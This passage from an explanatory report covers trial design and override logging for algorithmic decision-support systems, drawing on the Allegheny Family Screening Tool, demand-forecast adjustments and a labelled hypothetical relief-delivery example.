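That figure treats every decision as independent, but a careless operator tends to be careless repeatedly. If each operator sees *m* wrong recommendations and the correlation between the same person's errors is ρ, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 40 cases per operator and ρ = 0.2, the trial needs the following:

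| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones per operator | Operators per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 212 |
| 20% | 8 | 106 |

Raising the error rate halves the number of operators needed, which is why so many experiments do it. But frequent errors may keep people more alert than they would be at work. A reasonable compromise is to compare the displays at the higher rate, then have a smaller group use the better one for several full shifts at the real rate to see whether their attention fades. Each operator could also use both displays on different cases, in random order. This usually reduces the number of operators needed, although habits from one display may carry over to the other.

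Detecting rare but serious misses takes far more data. If operators catch all 60 wrong recommendations in a trial, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 5%. If they miss 1 wrong recommendation in 100, the trial needs about 300 wrong recommendations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would have to make about 10,000 recommendations to produce that many. No ordinary trial is that long, so a trial with no misses can't establish that operators will catch the rarest errors.

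The organisation should write down what counts as success before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick whichever measure improved. The relief agency could decide to release the explanation only if planners who see it save more time on average than planners with a bare recommendation, without sending more trucks down closed roads. It should also compare the planners who see the explanation with the system alone. If accepting every recommendation would have done better, the explanation isn't yet helping planners choose which ones to overrule.

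## Learning from overrides once the system is in use

A trial of a few weeks will miss the rarest errors, but a system in daily use eventually makes them. When an operator overrides a recommendation, the override can reveal information the system lacked, such as the news that route A had reopened. An organisation can use records of overrides to correct the system or its explanations, but it first has to work out which overrides were right.

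### Why override records are hard to read

The record usually contains only the result of the option that was chosen. If the relief planner overrules B and the truck takes 60 minutes on A, nobody learns how long B would have taken that day. Holstein and colleagues point out that staff at a child-abuse hotline can learn what an investigation would find only if someone decides to investigate. If staff dismiss a call that the system scored as high risk and nobody calls again, the child may have been safe, or nobody may have noticed the harm.

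Operators also choose which recommendations to overrule. Suppose 20% of deliveries arrive late when planners overrule the system and 10% when they accept its advice. Overrides may still have caused none of the delays, because planners probably overrule the system most often during floods, when every route is slow. A fair comparison needs cases that differ only in the system's advice. A software fault in Pennsylvania produced cases close to these.

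### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It uses county records about the people named in a call to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home, or reported again, within two years. A call worker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the call for a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could dismiss only with a supervisor's approval.

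For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores based on incomplete family histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones and analysed 11,802 referrals in which staff had a real choice.

| What the tool displayed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
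| Mandatory flag, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | Around 30% |

Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated among calls that warranted a mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%.

They were best at catching scores that were too low. The caseworkers who investigated the families never saw the score, so their findings are a fairly independent check. In the 11-to-15 range, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

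Staff did less well when scores were too high, since they still investigated most of the families the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. But in a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias in cases where dismissing a call required approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught errors because they could hear the allegation, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions without a score. The tool gave no explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded staff they didn't need to open the records. The second is a real risk, because the hospital planners in the nurse-scheduling study looked less at the shift plan when they had an explanation to read.

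### What the call workers thought the tool knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors at the same hotline, where the tool had been in use for about five years. Staff often had a specific reason for overruling it. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other, and the number of reports had raised the score. Staff also investigated a low-scoring case because a relative missing from the tool's data was visiting the child.

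Most of them, however, knew very little about what the tool took into account, because the county had deliberately told them little in case they manipulated the inputs to get the score they wanted. They tried to work it out by betting on scores, or by running the tool with and without a particular family member. Some of their conclusions were wrong. Several believed that a report with more people in it always scored higher, although additional children lowered the score. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

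The reasons in an override record are less reliable when staff misunderstand what the score includes. Some staff thought the allegation had little effect on the score, but the tool had used broad categories of allegation since 2018. A supervisor who raised or lowered the risk because they thought the score ignored the allegation could have been counting it twice.

Some disagreements never become overrides. One worker tried not to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, to avoid raising the score unfairly. An organisation that counts only overrides would record this as agreement with the tool. The tool also predicted events over two years, while staff were mainly judging whether the child was safe now, so an override could be right even if the prediction was accurate.

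### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions staff made with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

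| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The first row is calculated as if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, a rule it never used. Staff investigated fewer children overall, which can narrow a gap measured in percentage points, but the relative gap was also smaller. Black children were 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the hypothetical rule, and 16% more likely when staff decided.

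The corrected data also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and staff using it. The tool alone was more accurate in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the new one (48.4% against 50.4%), and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. If a change in how analysts identify children and exclude cases can reverse the ranking, a small difference in an organisation's own override records deserves little confidence.

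Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool had no significant effect on racial disparities compared with earlier practice. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used a longer series of 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The effects were concentrated among high-risk calls, where investigation is the default, so the default may have mattered more than the score. The larger dataset makes this the stronger evidence, but two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and other changes in the county could explain part of the reduction in the investigation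 gap.

Such changes are less likely to distort the results of a randomised experiment. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers in Larimer County, Colorado, access to a risk score for some calls but not others. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, it also reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, perhaps because workers with the score could concentrate on other details of the allegation. Only 4% of the children involved with the service there were Black, so the result on disparities is based on few families.

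Allegheny County has since revised its tool several times. The tool now predicts only removal from home, no longer uses public welfare records, and recommends dismissing some low-risk calls. AP (2023) reported in January that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool, and that US Justice Department lawyers had encouraged complaints about possible bias against people with disabilities. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), still describes the tool as in use. In a research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) said it planned to tell call workers which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse. Call workers otherwise have little chance to find out, because they do not learn what happens to families after a recommendation.

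### Adjustments to demand forecasts

Overrides are easier to judge in supply chains, where the system's forecast and the planner's can both be compared with the same sales figure. If a shop runs out of stock, though, its sales understate demand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes how staff from the companies' marketing, sales and production teams met to review the software's forecasts, taking account of promotions, weather and news about customers. The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed 8% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another.

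In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve it most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

Large changes probably helped because planners tended to make them when they knew something specific, such as the date of a promotion. Many small changes may have had no such basis. The working paper cites experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts without extra information.

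Planners may also compromise out of habit, moving part of the way from their own estimate to the system's forecast whatever they know. Suppose a planner always moves half the distance, which is a weight of advice of one half, and the system forecasts sales of 100 each week. One week, the planner knows about a promotion and correctly expects 200, but settles on 150, which is 50 too low. The next week, the planner has no news, guesses 120 and settles on 110. Sales are 100, so the change adds an error of 10. The planner should have stayed close to 200 in the first week and left the forecast alone in the second.

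People don't always split the difference between their own estimate and the system's. In a Colorado trial described in the county's summary, child-welfare staff relied less on a score when they had better information from elsewhere. An organisation can check what a planner does by recording the planner's own estimate and calculating the weight of advice. If the weight is the same whether or not the planner has news, the planner is probably splitting the difference.

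*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides of a data-driven tool at a car spare-parts retailer and concluded that organisations should reconsider the value of letting managers overrule such tools. Fogliato and colleagues, reviewing this field, add that the effect of overrides can differ between groups of decisions. They cite work by Van Donselaar and colleagues in which store managers could improve on an automated stock-ordering system by considering costs it ignored, such as handling goods in the shop. It therefore makes sense to find out which overrides help before restricting all of them.

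### Keeping an override log

A log needs enough detail to separate useful overrides from harmful ones, without taking much of the operator's time. It could work like this:

1. The software saves the recommendation, the explanation and every input exactly as the operator saw them, along with any inputs the operator changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault only because they had both the displayed scores and the corrected ones.
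2. When operators overrule a recommendation, they pick a reason from a short list and can add a sentence of their own.
3. The software selects a random sample of accepted recommendations for the same review.
4. Once outcomes are known, reviewers score both the recommendation and the operator's choice. They should not know which was which.
5. The organisation groups the results by reason. If a reason recurs and usually proves right, the missing fact becomes a new input. If the system can't obtain it, the screen shows a notice whenever that fact could change the recommendation.

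The relief planner's list could have five reasons: a fact the system lacks, a wrong or outdated fact, a need it ignores, a plan that can't be carried out, and "no specific fact". The free text is for details, such as which bridge had reopened.

Sometimes reviewers can't tell how the rejected option would have turned out. A hotline can look for later reports about the families it did not investigate, but some harm will never be discovered. When mistakes cost only money, the organisation can experiment. At the online retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure how managers' overrides of a pricing algorithm affected the business. Deliberately giving hotline workers wrong scores would be unethical, which is why the accidental fault in Allegheny County was so informative.

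### Six months of relief deliveries

Suppose the relief system makes 1,000 recommendations in six months. Planners accept 880 and overrule 120. Reviewers use road-office records and other drivers' travel times to work out which route would have been better. (These invented counts leave out overrides made for another need, such as the clinic on route C, because travel time is the wrong way to score them.)

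| Reason for the override | Overrides | Planner's route was better | System's route was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated fact | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Missing fact | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Plan can't be carried out | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| No specific fact | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | **120** | **68** | **52** |

The overrides corrected 68 errors and created 52, so planners made 16 more correct decisions than they would have by accepting everything.

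The reviewers also check a random 220 of the 880 accepted recommendations and find that 22 were wrong. This suggests about 88 wrong acceptances, although with a sample of this size the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 120. The system was therefore wrong about 156 times (68 overridden and 88 accepted), and planners caught about 44% of its errors. They also overruled about 6% of its right recommendations (52 of 844).

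Outdated road reports caused 15 of the 22 wrong acceptances. Scaled up, that is about 60 errors that planners missed, in addition to the 40 they caught. From the override records alone, the agency would have found the fault but fewer than half of the errors it caused. The agency should ask the road office to report reopenings directly to the system. Until the office does, the screen should show a notice with its telephone number whenever the route depends on an old report.

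The 40 overrides with no specific fact behind them did more harm than good. Without them, planners would have gained 36 correct decisions instead of 16. But the agency shouldn't ban them before reading the comments on the ten that helped. Those comments might show, for example, that several planners avoided the same hill on icy mornings, and the system has no data on ice.

Telling planners about these results may not be enough to change their behaviour. The forecasting working paper cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments even though the screen showed that the adjustments were costing them money. Asking planners a question when they override the system, such as "What do you know that the system doesn't?", might work better, but the agency would have to test it.

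### When people write for the form

An override log depends on honest entries, and operators have reasons not to give them. Allegheny County required staff to write a justification for overriding a mandatory flag, partly to make them reflect. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff considered this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When staff received a reply, it often explained why the score was right. One worker said, "we are told why we're wrong." Some workers stopped giving feedback, and some may have agreed with the tool to avoid the extra work.

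If the form requires a specific reason, a planner with six trucks waiting will pick whichever one is quickest to enter. The option "no specific fact" lets the planner answer honestly in one click. Reviewers can also compare stated reasons with other records. If a planner often gives closed roads as the reason on days when the road office lists none, the entries need a closer look. Operators are more likely to write useful comments if they hear what changed as a result, for example that the system now receives updates about reopened roads.

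Pressure to agree with the system does more damage, because it removes overrides that would have revealed the system's errors. Staff at the hotline knew of monthly meetings about how often they overrode mandatory flags. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in some months, and some admitted agreeing with the tool against their own judgement. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." A manager who saw overrides fall after such meetings could easily conclude that the tool had improved. Organisations should therefore not set targets for the override rate, and should keep checking accepted recommendations, because these include the ones staff disagreed with but did not override.

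Blame could have a similar effect. When an override turns out badly, the log shows who was responsible, but an operator who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Accepting is then safer for the operator even when it is worse for the delivery. Removing all accountability would probably also be a mistake, because research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found that social accountability reduces automation bias. Managers can instead hold operators responsible for how they decided, whether they accepted or overrode the recommendation.

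If the road office confirms that A is open and the river floods it again ten minutes after the truck leaves, the log should record that B was the better route, but the planner's manager should treat the override as a good decision.
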